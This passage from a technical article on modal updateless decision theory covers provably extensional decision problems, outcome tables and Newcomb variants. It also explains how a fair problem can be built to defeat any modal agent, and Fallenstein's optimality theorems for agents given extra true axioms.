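The left side simplifies to ¬□⊥. Since GL proves □⊤, the right side simplifies to □¬□⊥. The implication becomes ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, which means "if PA is consistent, then PA proves that it is consistent". This is false by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and GL proves no false closed formulas, so GL does not prove it.

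The two formulas correspond to two agents. One always takes action 1. The other has T₁ = ¬□⊥ and T₂ = □⊥, so it takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. Both agents in fact take action 1, but PA can prove this only about the agent that always does. A universe that gives its best outcome when □a₁ holds therefore gives the two agents different outcomes.

GL does prove a weaker statement for every problem P:

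[(a ↔ b) ∧ □(a ↔ b)] → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

Any modal decision problem gives two agents the same outcome if PA proves that they take the same action. A provably extensional problem gives them the same outcome whenever they take the same action, even if PA can't prove that they do.

### When a variable stands inside a box

A problem that fails the quick test may still be provably extensional, because the boxed variable may make no difference. In □(a₁ → a₁) this is obvious. It is less obvious for a universe that pays ten dollars if the agent takes action 1 and PA does not prove "PA does not prove that the agent takes action 1", and five otherwise:

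P₁(a) = a₁ ∧ ¬□¬□a₁, P₂(a) = ¬P₁(a).

If PA is consistent, it can't prove that any sentence is unprovable. GL proves the corresponding formula, □¬□a₁ → □⊥, which follows from a general theorem listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the converse is immediate. We can therefore replace □¬□a₁ with □⊥, which turns P₁ into a₁ ∧ ¬□⊥. Since a₁ no longer appears inside a box, the problem passes the check.

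In fact, a problem is provably extensional exactly when GL proves it equivalent to one that passes the quick test. To see why with two actions, substitute each of the four combinations of ⊤ and ⊥ for b₁ and b₂ in the extensionality condition. Together, the results show that Pⱼ(a₁, a₂) is equivalent to

[a₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ Pⱼ(⊤,⊤)] ∨ [a₁ ∧ ¬a₂ ∧ Pⱼ(⊤,⊥)] ∨ [¬a₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ Pⱼ(⊥,⊤)] ∨ [¬a₁ ∧ ¬a₂ ∧ Pⱼ(⊥,⊥)],

where the variables stand outside every box.

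If the formula has no obvious simplification, GL's decision procedure determines whether GL proves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the procedure as a search through finite trees of possible worlds, up to a depth that depends on the formula. GL proves the formula exactly when no such tree contains a world where the formula is false.

For the problem that rewards the agent when □a₁ holds, a tree with two worlds gives a counterexample to the condition. World w has access only to world v. At w both agents take action 1. At v the agent described by a takes action 1 and the agent described by b takes action 2. Then a ↔ b and □a₁ hold at w, but □b₁ does not. The condition is false at w, so GL does not prove it.

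A problem can also fail the condition only because of combinations of actions that no agent produces. One example is P₁(a) = a₁ ∧ (¬a₂ ∨ □a₁), with P₂(a) = ¬P₁(a). Every agent takes exactly one action, so if a₁ is true then a₂ is false, and □a₁ never affects the outcome. But the condition also covers the case where a₁ and a₂ are both true, and in that case the outcome depends on □a₁. Replacing a₂ with ¬a₁ fixes this, because it makes P₁ equivalent to a₁.

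Other problems treat all agents fairly in fact, but GL can't prove it. Suppose that action 2 pays five dollars and action 1 pays ten, except that action 1 pays nothing if PA proves that the agent won't take it:

- Ten dollars: a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁
- Five dollars: ¬a₁
- Nothing: a₁ ∧ □¬a₁

PA proves only true sentences, so if an agent takes action 1, PA does not prove that it won't. Every agent that takes action 1 therefore gets ten dollars. But this argument relies on PA being sound, which GL does not assume, and the condition is false in the two-world tree above. The word "provably" in the definition excludes such problems for good reason, since modal UDT using plain PA takes the five dollars here.

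### The outcome table

In a provably extensional problem, we can find the outcome of an action by looking at the agent that always takes it. For action i, substitute ⊤ for aᵢ and ⊥ for the other action variables in P₁, …, Pᵣ. This gives r closed formulas, exactly one of which is true. If the true one is the formula for outcome j, then action i leads to outcome j, written f(i) = j.

The *outcome table* is the list f(1), …, f(m). Any agent that takes action i gets the outcome f(i), because it does the same as the agent that always takes i, and extensionality gives them the same outcome. So no agent can do better than the best entry in the table.

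A person can compute the table with the level calculation, one closed formula at a time, without solving any equations for the agent. But the agent's proof system may be too weak to prove that the table is correct. A fair problem may contain closed boxed formulas, and PA leaves many of these undecided.

Consider a problem in which action 2 is best if □□⊥ holds, and otherwise action 1 is best:

P₁(a) = (□□⊥ ∧ a₂) ∨ (¬□□⊥ ∧ a₁), P₂(a) = ¬P₁(a).

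Both variables stand outside the boxes, so the problem passes the quick test. Substituting (⊤,⊥) reduces P₁ to ¬□□⊥, and substituting (⊥,⊤) reduces it to □□⊥. The levels give:

| Level | □□⊥ | Action 1 leads to | Action 2 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | outcome 2 | outcome 1 |
| 1 | true | outcome 2 | outcome 1 |
| 2 and above | false | outcome 1 | outcome 2 |

The settled values are the true ones, so f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 2, and action 1 is best. But PA+n proves a closed formula only if it holds at every level from n up. PA+2 therefore proves that action 1 leads to the best outcome, while PA and PA+1 do not. Nor do they prove the reverse, since it is false. So modal UDT using plain PA takes its default action, which may be the wrong one.

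This problem is fair because it gives every agent the same reward for the same action, but the reward depends on a mathematical fact that some agents can't establish. The fact could also be about another program. For example, a universe could reward an agent for doing the opposite of what some fixed program does. If that program's action is written as a closed formula, the problem still passes the quick test.

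### Two versions of Newcomb's problem

Whether Newcomb's problem passes this check depends on how the predictor works. In the version worked through earlier, from Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), the predictor runs the agent. With one-boxing as action 1, the formulas for the four outcomes, from best to worst, are ⊥, a₁, ¬a₁ and ⊥. They contain no □, so the problem is provably extensional. One-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000.

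Slepnev points out that both entries in this outcome table follow from the universe's source code alone. Any agent that reasons in PA can therefore prove them, which is not true of the entries in the □□⊥ problem.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a predictor that instead searches through all PA proofs until it finds one that settles the agent's choice. It puts the million in the second box if that proof shows the agent one-boxes. If the proof shows the agent two-boxes, or if no proof settles the choice, it leaves the box empty. PA is consistent, so it never proves both that the agent one-boxes and that it two-boxes, and the second box contains the million exactly when □a₁ is true.

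The variable now stands inside a □, so the quick test does not apply. The two agents from Fallenstein's counterexample show that the problem is not extensional:

| Outcome | Formula | Agent that always one-boxes | Agent that one-boxes if PA is consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | □a₁ ∧ ¬a₁ | false | false |
| $1,000,000 | □a₁ ∧ a₁ | true | false |
| $1,000 | ¬□a₁ ∧ ¬a₁ | false | false |
| Nothing | ¬□a₁ ∧ a₁ | false | true |

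Both agents take one box. The agent that always does so gets a million dollars, and the other gets nothing because PA can't prove what it will do. One-boxing has no single outcome, so this problem has no outcome table. Two-boxing always yields $1,000, because PA never proves that a two-boxing agent takes one box. Fallenstein and Soares found that modal UDT takes its default action in this version of the problem.

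The 2019 LessWrong discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* is about the complaint that all problems like Newcomb's are unfair because the predictor analyses the agent's algorithm. The opening post gives the answer from the paper that introduced functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory, which is that the prediction depends only on the agent's decision and not on other details of its algorithm. That is correct if the predictor runs the agent, but wrong if it searches for proofs, since the two agents in the table make the same decision and get different predictions.

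A problem that fails the test can still be important. One participant in the discussion counts a problem as fair if it captures some aspect of a real-world problem, and real predictors rarely have a perfect copy of the agent to run. Another suggests a predictor that learns from many earlier rounds. It would eventually learn the agent's policy whatever the agent's source code, so only the policy would matter. Both notions of fairness are broader than provable extensionality, and the guarantee for modal UDT does not extend to them.

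A third participant had defined fair problems in three roughly equivalent ways: as single-player games, as programs with a halting oracle, and as formulas of provability logic, but had not found such a definition for programs without an oracle.

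## Building a fair problem that defeats a given agent

In every fair problem, some agent that always takes the same action does as well as any agent can. But no single agent finds the best action in every fair problem. For any modal decision theory, we can write down a fair problem in which it misses the best outcome, while an agent that ignores the problem gets it.

### The informal argument

The idea comes from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 LessWrong post in which the user drnickbone looked for fair problems where causal decision theory (CDT) does better than timeless decision theory (TDT), Eliezer Yudkowsky's forerunner of updateless decision theory. A TDT agent chooses as though it were settling what its program does everywhere the program runs, including inside a predictor's simulation, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem and leaves with $1,000,000. A CDT agent considers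 only what its act causes. The boxes' contents are already fixed when it chooses, so it takes both and leaves with $1,000.

In one such problem, a truthful predictor, Omega, announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in the second box if the simulated agent took only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The first box holds $1,000 either way. A real TDT agent reasons that it will choose whatever the simulated agent chose, so it takes only the second box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes as usual and gets $1,001,000. Any other agent that works out what the simulated agent did can get the same amount. If Omega puts more in the first box, up to $1,000,000, the CDT agent can get up to twice as much as the TDT agent.

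This trick works only against agents that take one box. If Omega simulated a CDT agent instead, that agent would take both boxes, the second box would be empty, and nobody could get more than $1,000.

drnickbone's other problem is more general. Omega offers ten boxes, of which the agent may take one. Omega has simulated a TDT agent many times and put $1,000,000 in the box that agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest number if there was a tie. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 10%, and that is the best chance a TDT agent can have. It reaches 10% by picking a box at random. Omega then finds a ten-way tie and uses box 1, so anyone else can take box 1 and be certain of the money. With more boxes, the TDT agent's chance becomes as small as one likes. Nothing here depends on TDT in particular, and Omega could simulate an agent of any other kind.

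drnickbone contrasts these problems with a plainly unfair one, in which Omega leaves the second box empty if the agent in the room runs TDT. In the two problems above, Omega never examines the agent in the room. Two agents that take the same boxes get the same money, whatever their reasons. One could still complain that Omega "rewards irrationality", but as drnickbone points out, defenders of CDT make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem.

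Some readers thought the problem was still unfair, only less obviously, because a TDT agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated, while every other agent knows it is real. One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagined two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, whose source code differs only in a comment. If Omega reveals that it simulated Alice, Bob can see that he is not the simulated program and safely take both boxes.

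A modal agent cannot escape this way, because its action depends only on its formula. Even for ordinary programs, the escape only moves the difficulty to another problem, the one where Omega simulates Bob instead. drnickbone's post anticipates this, noting that if Omega has to reveal the exact source code it simulated, each version of TDT still loses on the problem where Omega simulates that version.

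Another reader doubted that the problem was well defined. The problem includes Omega's simulation of an agent facing that same problem, so its description refers to itself. Ordinary English can't settle whether such a description has a solution, but Fallenstein's version in provability logic can.

### The construction

For any modal decision theory T with at least two actions and at least two outcomes, we want a problem that gives the second-best outcome to agents that do what T does on that same problem, and the best outcome to all other agents.

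1. Write a template with two lists of variables, a for the action of the agent that is playing and b for the action of T:

   F₁(a,b) = ¬(a ↔ b), F₂(a,b) = a ↔ b, and Fⱼ(a,b) = ⊥ for every j above 2.

2. Find closed formulas B = B₁, …, Bₘ such that GL ⊢ Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(F(B,B)) for every action i. The fixed point theorem supplies them, because every variable in T stands inside a box.

3. Put B in place of b. The problem is P(a) = F(a,B).

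P is a proper decision problem. F₂ is the negation of F₁ and the other formulas are ⊥, so GL proves that exactly one formula in the list is true, whatever the agent does.

P is also provably extensional by the quick test, because the variables a occur only outside boxes. B may contain many boxes, but it contains no variables.

T's action on P is the solution A of the equations Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(A)). Since P(B) is the same as F(B,B), B solves these equations by step 2. Solutions are unique up to provable equivalence, so GL ⊢ A ↔ B. T therefore acts as B does, F₂ is true, and T gets the second-best outcome.

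It remains to find an agent that does better. T is a decision theory, so exactly one formula in B is true, say Bₖ. If an agent always takes the same action i ≠ k, then aᵢ is true and Bᵢ is false, so a ↔ B is false and the agent gets the best outcome.

There is a shortcut for computing B. GL proves that a ↔ b is true when both lists are B, so F(B,B) is equivalent to ⊥, ⊤, ⊥, …, ⊥. Hence

GL ⊢ Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(⊥, ⊤, ⊥, …, ⊥).

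B is the action T takes in a universe where the outcome is always the second-best one. T's action depends only on what is provable about the outcome T gets, and it is provable that T gets the second-best outcome on P. So T must act the same way in both universes, although a different action would have led to a better outcome on P.

The problem has to compare the player with a fixed theory T. A reader of drnickbone's post suggested a simpler game in which Omega simulates whoever is playing and puts $100 in the box the simulation didn't choose. In the template, this means using a for both lists. But F(a,a) gives every agent the second-best outcome, so the game can't show that any agent is worse than another.

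If there are more than two outcomes, we can make T's loss larger by giving the formula a ↔ b to the worst outcome instead of the second-best. The same proof then shows that T gets the worst outcome while a constant agent gets the best.

### Modal UDT on the problem built against it

Let T be modal UDT using plain PA, with two actions and two outcomes. The shortcut lets us find B by running the level calculation in a universe where outcome 1 never occurs and outcome 2 always does. L(1,i) is the search for a proof that action i gives the best outcome, outcome 1. In this universe, it succeeds at a level exactly when B does not take action i at any lower level. The searches for the second-best outcome succeed at every level.

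| Level | L(1,1): action 1 gives the best | L(1,2): action 2 gives the best | L(2,1): action 1 gives the second-best | B's action | What an agent that always takes action 2 gets from P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | 1 | best |
| 1 | false | true | true | 2 | second-best |
| 2 | false | false | true | 1 | best |
| 3 | false | false | true | 1 | best |

At level 0 every search succeeds, and modal UDT takes action 1. At level 1 the first search fails because B took action 1 at level 0 without getting the best outcome. B did not take action 2 at level 0, so L(1,2) still holds and B switches to action 2. By level 2, L(1,2) fails too, so B searches for the second-best outcome and takes action 1, the first on the list. Nothing changes after that, so modal UDT takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that always takes action 2 gets the best.

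We can read formulas for B off the table. B₂ is true only at level 1, so it is equivalent to ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥, and B₁ is equivalent to □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥. Written with these formulas, P no longer mentions modal UDT. It is much like the □□⊥ example of a fair problem, in which the better action depends on a fact about consistency that PA can't prove.

The search L(2,2) also succeeds at every level, so PA proves "if I take action 2, I get the second-best outcome". This is another spurious implication, since any agent that takes action 2 gets the best outcome. Unlike in the ten-dollar problem, the agent that proves this implication misses the best outcome.

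Modal UDT with a stronger proof system still fails on a problem built against that system. If the agent uses PA+n, B takes action 1 at levels 0 to n, action 2 at level n + 1, and action 1 from level n + 2 on. As n grows, the switch to action 2 comes at a higher level, but the agent always ends with action 1 and gets the second-best outcome. The problem is different for each n, however, and modal UDT using PA+1 gets the best outcome on the problem built against PA.

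### What follows from the construction

For every modal decision theory T, there is a provably extensional problem on which some constant agent gets a better outcome than T. So no modal decision theory is best on all provably extensional problems.

The problem depends on the theory it is built to defeat. No fair problem defeats every agent, because the agent that always takes the best action for that problem is optimal on it. The winner also isn't a better decision theory than the loser. The agent that always takes action 2 beats modal UDT above, but it fails in a universe that pays ten dollars for action 1 and five for action 2. The construction yields this universe when T is the agent that always takes action 2.

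Modal agents are deterministic, and Paul Christiano suggested that this might be why a fair problem can defeat them. If an agent could toss a coin that the universe can't observe, no universe could reliably reward acting differently from that agent. Fallenstein replied with drnickbone's ten-box problem, in which Omega needs to know only the agent's probabilities, not how the coin falls, and the randomising agent still does worse than one that takes box 1.

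### Whether the loser merely lacks a fact

Christiano answered that the ten-box problem relies on a computational trick. To choose well, the CDT agent must first work out what the UDT agent would do, so it has to think for longer than the UDT agent does. Its better result is then unsurprising, just as it would be if the CDT agent had eleven years of computing time and the UDT agent had ten. If someone told the UDT agent what the CDT agent decides, the UDT agent could do just as well. On this view, the CDT agent does better because it knows something the UDT agent doesn't, not because it is wiser.

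In the modal version, searches have no time limit and the winning agent does no thinking, so the counterpart of thinking longer is using a stronger proof system. The person who picked the winning agent is the one who used the stronger system, since they have to know that B₁ is true to know that "always take action 2" beats modal UDT on P.

PA does not prove B₁, because B₁ is false at level 1 of the table. There is also a more general argument. Suppose PA proved that the agent takes action 1. Then it would prove that the agent does not take action 2, and so it would vacuously prove "if I take action 2, I get the best outcome". The agent's search for the best outcome would succeed, and it would take an action that provably leads to that outcome. Since everything PA proves is true, the agent would get the best outcome, but it actually gets the second-best.

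Someone would have to tell the loser the utility of action 2, which depends on B₁, a fact about the loser's own action. Telling it the winner's decision would not be enough, because PA already proves that an agent that always takes action 2 takes action 2.

Suppose we add B₁ to PA as an axiom and run modal UDT on the same problem P. PA with an extra axiom proves a closed formula exactly when the formula holds at every level where the axiom holds, by the same reasoning as for PA+n. B₁ holds at every level except 1, so the searches now skip level 1.

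| Level | First successful search | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action 1 gives the best | 1 | second-best |
| 1 | Action 2 gives the best | 2 | second-best |
| 2 | Action 2 gives the best | 2 | best |
| 3 and above | Action 2 gives the best | 2 | best |

The informed agent takes action 2 and gets the best outcome, as Christiano's objection implies. Its extra axiom, B₁, remains true because it is about a different agent, modal UDT using plain PA, which still takes action 1.

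A new problem defeats the informed agent for the same reason. If we repeat the construction against modal UDT with the axiom B₁, the new B takes action 1 at level 0, action 2 at levels 1 and 2, and action 1 from level 3 on. The informed agent gets the second-best outcome on this problem because B₁ rules out only level 1, and doing better also requires ruling out level 2.

Christiano described a similar case for Newcomb's problem. Let the chance that the big box contains $1,000,000 equal the chance that a UDT agent takes one box *after being told that the CDT agent takes both*. A UDT agent facing this problem is told the same thing, and does best by taking one box and collecting $1,000,000. The CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. Telling the UDT agent what the CDT agent does doesn't help it, because the chance that the big box is full already depends on how a UDT agent acts when told.

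The objection therefore doesn't refute the theorem, which compares agents only by their outcomes, not by what they can prove. No amount of advance information makes one agent best on every fair problem. The objection does undermine the idea that modal UDT loses because of a flaw in its reasoning that a better decision theory would correct. Any replacement would also have a problem that punishes it, and adding one true axiom was enough to prevent modal UDT's loss on the problem in the table.

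This suggests a weaker standard. We first fix a fair problem and a competitor, then give modal UDT a proof system that can prove both what the competitor does and what outcome it gets. Modal UDT must then do at least as well as that competitor. An agent-punishing problem is not a counterexample, because the proof system it targets can't prove that any competitor gets the best outcome. If it could, modal UDT would have found an action that provably leads to that outcome and taken it.

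## Proving that a well-informed agent gets the best outcome

Adding one true axiom was enough for modal UDT to succeed on the problem designed to make it fail. In November 2014 Fallenstein proved that the same approach works on every fair (provably extensional) problem. For each such problem, there is a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get if it searches for proofs in PA+φ (PA with φ as an extra axiom).

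The formula φ depends on the problem. For any fixed φ, there is a fair problem on which modal UDT using PA+φ fails to get the best outcome, although it would succeed on that problem with a different formula.

The definition of the agent changes only in its search formula, which becomes

L(j,i) = □(φ → (aᵢ → uⱼ)).

If φ is ¬□ⁿ⊥, this is the earlier agent that searches in PA+n.

### The extra axiom

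The simplest choice of φ is the outcome table itself. Let f(i) again be the outcome that action i leads to, and let Eᵢ be the closed formula for "an agent that always takes action i gets outcome f(i)". To write Eᵢ, take the problem's formula for outcome f(i) and substitute ⊤ for aᵢ and ⊥ for the other action variables. Then

φ = E₁ ∧ E₂ ∧ … ∧ Eₘ.

Each Eᵢ is true by the definition of the table, so φ is true. (Fallenstein's text runs the conjunction up to the number of outcomes, which is a slip, since the table has one row per action. A similar slip in the formula for the default action swaps the two numbers in the last pair searched, which should be outcome r with action m.)

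In the earlier problem where action 2 is best if □□⊥ holds and action 1 is best otherwise, both rows of the table reduce to ¬□□⊥. PA+φ is then the same system as PA+2, so modal UDT takes action 1 and gets the best outcome. In the problem designed to make modal UDT using PA fail, both rows reduce to B₁, the axiom that let the agent succeed.

Giving the agent this axiom is not circular, because one can work out φ from the problem alone, before choosing the agent's proof system.

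### The proof

Let A₁, …, Aₘ and U₁, …, Uᵣ be the closed formulas for the action modal UDT takes and the outcome it gets when it uses PA+φ on the problem. Let t be the best outcome in the table, and s the lowest-numbered action that leads to it. No agent can do better than t. The proof shows that modal UDT takes action s.

1. PA proves that exactly one of A₁, …, Aₘ is true. So PA proves that if Aᵢ is true, the agent's action formulas have the same truth values as those of the agent that always takes action i.
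2. By provable extensionality, PA also proves that if Aᵢ is true, the two agents get the same outcome.
3. The axiom φ specifies that outcome. PA+φ therefore proves Aₛ → Uₜ, and the search stops at outcome t and action s if it has not stopped before.
4. Suppose the search stops earlier, at some outcome j and action i. The agent then takes action i, so Aᵢ is true. PA+φ has proved Aᵢ → Uⱼ. Since φ is true and PA is sound, PA+φ proves only true sentences, so Uⱼ is true as well. The agent gets outcome j, which means that f(i) = j.
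5. If j is better than t, this is impossible, because t is the best outcome in the table. If j is t, then i comes before s in the search and also leads to t, but s was the lowest-numbered action that does. So the search does not stop earlier, and the agent takes action s.

Modal UDT can carry out the first three steps, since they are proofs in PA+φ. Steps 4 and 5 rely on the soundness of PA+φ, which PA+φ can't prove. The agent may therefore be unable to prove that it will take the best action. For example, in the problem that pays five dollars for action 1 and ten for action 2, modal UDT using PA takes action 2, although PA can't prove that it will.

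A different tie-breaking rule might change which action the agent takes, but the agent would still get t.

Step 3 uses only one row of the table, Eₛ, so the proof would still work if the other rows were left out of φ. But whoever writes this shorter axiom must already know which action is best.

### Why the search must begin with the best outcome

Even with the outcome table as an axiom, modal UDT has to reason about its own action, because the table describes agents that always take the same action. An agent with the same information can go wrong in this reasoning if it searches in a different order.

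*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent that considers its actions one at a time. For each action, it tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action leads to. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The payoff depends only on the action, and PA proves the true payoff of every action, so the agent already has the information that φ would provide.

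Suppose this agent chooses between five dollars and ten. It first tries the payoff five for taking the five, and the payoff zero for taking the ten. If PA proves that the agent takes the five, then PA also proves "if I take the ten, I get zero", because the "if" part is provably false. The agent tries zero first, so it records zero for the ten. It records five for the five, so it takes the five. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if it is provable that I take the five, then I take the five". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the five. PA is sound, so the agent does take it, even though PA also proves that the ten pays ten.

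Benson-Tilsen proved that, if one knows only which actions and payoffs are possible, the order in which an agent tries pairs of actions and payoffs guarantees the best result only if the highest possible payoff is tried with every action before any other payoff. (Starting with an imaginary payoff higher than all the real ones also works, and has the same effect as the chicken rule.) Modal UDT meets this condition, since it tries the best outcome with every action before the second-best.

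Modal UDT also needs a finite list of outcomes. It considers an outcome only after the searches for all better ones have failed, so if infinitely many outcomes ranked above t, it would never reach t. An infinite list would also make its defining formula infinitely long. Benson-Tilsen's agent can handle infinitely many payoffs because its search for each action stops at or before the true payoff.

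### What a false axiom does

If φ is false, step 4 fails, because a proof in PA+φ no longer guarantees that its conclusion is true. In the extreme case where φ is ⊥, PA+φ proves everything, so the agent takes action 1 whatever the problem is.

A false axiom can harm the agent even if it is consistent with PA. In the earlier problem, action 2 is best if □□⊥ holds and action 1 is best otherwise. If the agent is given the false axiom □□⊥, its system is still consistent because PA can't refute □□⊥, but its searches cover only levels 0 and 1, where □□⊥ holds.

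| Level | First successful search | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action 1 gives the best | 1 | second-best |
| 1 | Action 2 gives the best | 2 | best |
| 2 and above | Action 2 gives the best | 2 | second-best |

The agent has a valid proof from its axioms that action 2 leads to the best outcome. It takes action 2 and gets the second-best outcome. With the true axiom ¬□□⊥, it would have taken action 1 and got the best outcome.

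If the axiom φ is false, the theorem no longer guarantees the best outcome, but the agent may still get it. With φ = ⊥, for example, the agent does as well as possible whenever action 1 is best.

### Why fairness has to be provable

Step 2 uses extensionality inside a proof, so the argument does not cover problems that are fair but not provably fair. The next problem is one of these, and modal UDT does badly on it even though PA proves the outcome table.

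Action 1 pays five dollars. Action 2 pays ten, except that it pays nothing if PA proves that the agent won't take it and does not also prove that the agent will:

- Ten dollars: a₂ ∧ ¬(□¬a₂ ∧ ¬□a₂)
- Five dollars: ¬a₂
- Nothing: a₂ ∧ □¬a₂ ∧ ¬□a₂

PA never proves that an agent won't take an action if the agent in fact takes it. So every agent that takes action 2 gets ten dollars, and every agent that takes action 1 gets five. For the agent that always takes action 2, the formula □a₂ becomes □⊤, which PA proves, so PA can rule out the exception. PA therefore proves both rows of the table, and adding φ to PA adds nothing. The level calculation for modal UDT gives:

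| Level | First successful search | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action 1 gives ten | 1 | five |
| 1 | Action 2 gives ten | 2 | nothing |
| 2 and above | Action 1 gives five | 1 | five |

Modal UDT takes action 1 and gets five dollars. At level 1, however, it takes action 2, which it did not take at level 0, so the exception applies and it gets nothing. Because of this one level, PA can't prove "if I take action 2, I get ten dollars". PA can prove what an agent that always takes action 2 gets, but it can't prove that modal UDT would get the same by taking action 2.

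Consistency axioms don't help here. An agent using PA+n takes action 1 at levels 0 to n, takes action 2 and gets nothing at level n + 1, and takes action 1 again from level n + 2 on. So if a problem is fair but not provably fair, adding the outcome table as an axiom may not be enough to guarantee the best outcome.

A different true axiom, □□⊥ → □⊥, does help here. It is false only at level 1, so an agent with this axiom ignores the one level where action 2 pays nothing. The agent takes action 2 at every level from 1 on. From level 2 on, □¬a₂ is false, so the exception does not apply and the agent gets ten dollars. But the theorem's proof gives only the outcome table, and does not guarantee that every problem of this kind has a helpful axiom.

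### Why spurious proofs do no harm

The argument in *Third-person counterfactuals*, a later post by Fallenstein, shows why spurious proofs about untaken actions can't cost an informed agent anything.

Suppose PA+φ proves that the agent does not take action i. Then it also proves "if I take action i, outcome 1 occurs", where outcome 1 is the top outcome on the list. So at least one search for outcome 1 succeeds, and the agent takes the first action for which it succeeds. Everything PA+φ proves is true, so the agent gets outcome 1. Therefore, unless the agent gets outcome 1, PA+φ does not rule out any of its actions.

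If φ contains the outcome table, PA+φ proves that each action i leads to its true outcome f(i). If it also proved that action i leads to some other outcome, it would prove that the agent does not take action i, and the agent would get outcome 1. So if the agent gets anything worse than outcome 1, PA+φ proves exactly one outcome for each action, the true one.

This resolves the five-and-ten problem for modal UDT. Suppose PA proved "if I take the ten, I get nothing". PA also proves that taking the ten pays ten dollars, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent would then get the best outcome, ten dollars, so it can't be taking the five.

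In the problem designed to defeat modal UDT using PA, the agent lost, and there was a spurious proof about action 2. PA lacked the true row for action 2, so it could not combine that row with the spurious statement to prove that the agent won't take action 2. The axiom B₁ supplies that row.

The argument also explains why an informed agent sometimes can't predict itself. In the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs the agent, no agent can get the top outcome of $1,001,000. PA+φ therefore can't rule out either action, so it can't prove which one the agent takes.

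According to a reply to Fallenstein's theorem, Fallenstein also checked the version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule, and the result should hold there too.

### Doing at least as well as a rival

The first theorem applies to an agent that can prove what the best action leads to. Christiano suggested a comparison that also covers agents with less information, and Fallenstein proved it.

Let T be any modal decision theory, and suppose that T takes action s and gets outcome t on some provably extensional problem. Let φ be a true closed formula such that PA+φ proves both of these facts. Then modal UDT using PA+φ gets an outcome at least as good as t on that problem.

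The proof is close to the previous one, with s and t now standing for what T does and gets:

1. PA+φ proves that T takes action s. By extensionality, it also proves that T gets the same outcome as the agent that always takes s. Since PA+φ proves that T gets t, it proves that the agent that always takes s gets t.
2. By the argument already given, PA+φ then proves Aₛ → Uₜ for modal UDT itself.
3. Modal UDT therefore stops at outcome t and action s, if it has not stopped before. Wherever it stops, it gets the outcome it was searching for, because PA+φ proves only true sentences. The search runs from best to worst, so that outcome is t or better.

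The first theorem's guarantee of the best outcome follows if T is the agent that always takes the best action. The comparative theorem adds a minimum for agents that can't identify the best action. Suppose that action 1 pays $100 if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise, while action 2 always pays $50:

- $100: a₁ ∧ ¬□⊥
- $50: ¬a₁
- Nothing: a₁ ∧ □⊥

The best available outcome is $100, but PA can't prove that action 1 pays it. PA proves that the agent that always takes action 2 gets $50, so modal UDT using plain PA must get at least $50. The level calculation shows that it gets exactly $50. With the axiom ¬□⊥ added to PA, it gets $100.

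An agent can also do better than this minimum. If we swap the numbers of the two actions, so that action 1 is the safe $50, modal UDT using plain PA gets $100. At level 0, the only level where □⊥ holds, the agent takes the safe action, so "If I take action 2, I get $100" is true at every level, and PA proves it. PA still can't prove that an agent that always takes action 2 gets $100.

If PA+φ can prove which actions several rival agents take and which outcomes they get, modal UDT does at least as well as the best of them. It doesn't have to take the same action as any of them, since it may find a better one first.

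The theorem requires PA+φ to prove both the rival's action and its outcome. Proving the action is not enough, because PA always proves which action a constant agent takes but often can't prove what the agent gets. The outcome alone is also insufficient. In the agent-punishing problem built against modal UDT using PA, a rival that takes action 2 if B₁ is true and action 1 if B₂ is true always does the opposite of B, so PA proves that it gets the best outcome. But PA can't prove which action the rival takes, and modal UDT gets only the second-best outcome.

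Christiano also thought that UDT might be essentially the only decision theory that can match any competitor when told that competitor's choice. Fallenstein's theorem shows that modal UDT has a property of this kind, but not whether other theories also have it.

### The earlier version with bounded proofs

The first version of the optimality result covered agents that search only proofs up to a fixed length. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proved it in 2014, during Easwaran's two-day visit to MIRI. According to *Third-person counterfactuals*, on the first morning they considered judging an agent by whether another agent would have done better, or by whether the same agent would have done better with a different action. They chose the comparison with other agents because it seemed easier to reason about, and were surprised by how quickly it led to a proof.

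A limit on proof length would change only one half of the modal proof. That half would have to show that Aₛ → Uₜ has a proof short enough for the agent to find, not just that a proof exists. The soundness argument would stay the same, since anything the agent proves would still be true.

Fallenstein described the bounded version as more complicated and promised to post it later, but it does not appear to have been published. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) left open the more general question of whether bounded proof searches could replace unlimited ones in all the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues. It also proposed extending their Haskell program to calculate how long a proof each search would need to allow.

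## Choosing how many consistency axioms to add

Adding the outcome table as an axiom works for any provably extensional problem, but each new problem needs a new axiom, and someone has to work out the table first. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that the consistency axioms ¬□ⁿ⊥ can be used instead. For each provably extensional problem, there is a number n such that modal UDT using PA+n gets the best available outcome, so the agent's designer only has to choose n.

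### Why consistency axioms are enough

The simplification appears in a comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, the post that proves the comparative theorem. It relies on the fact that for every closed formula φ there is an n such that PA+n proves either φ or ¬φ. (The commenter wrote "every modal formula", but no PA+n decides a bare variable p.) The commenter first called this fact an unpublished folk theorem and later added that it is in Boolos's textbook.

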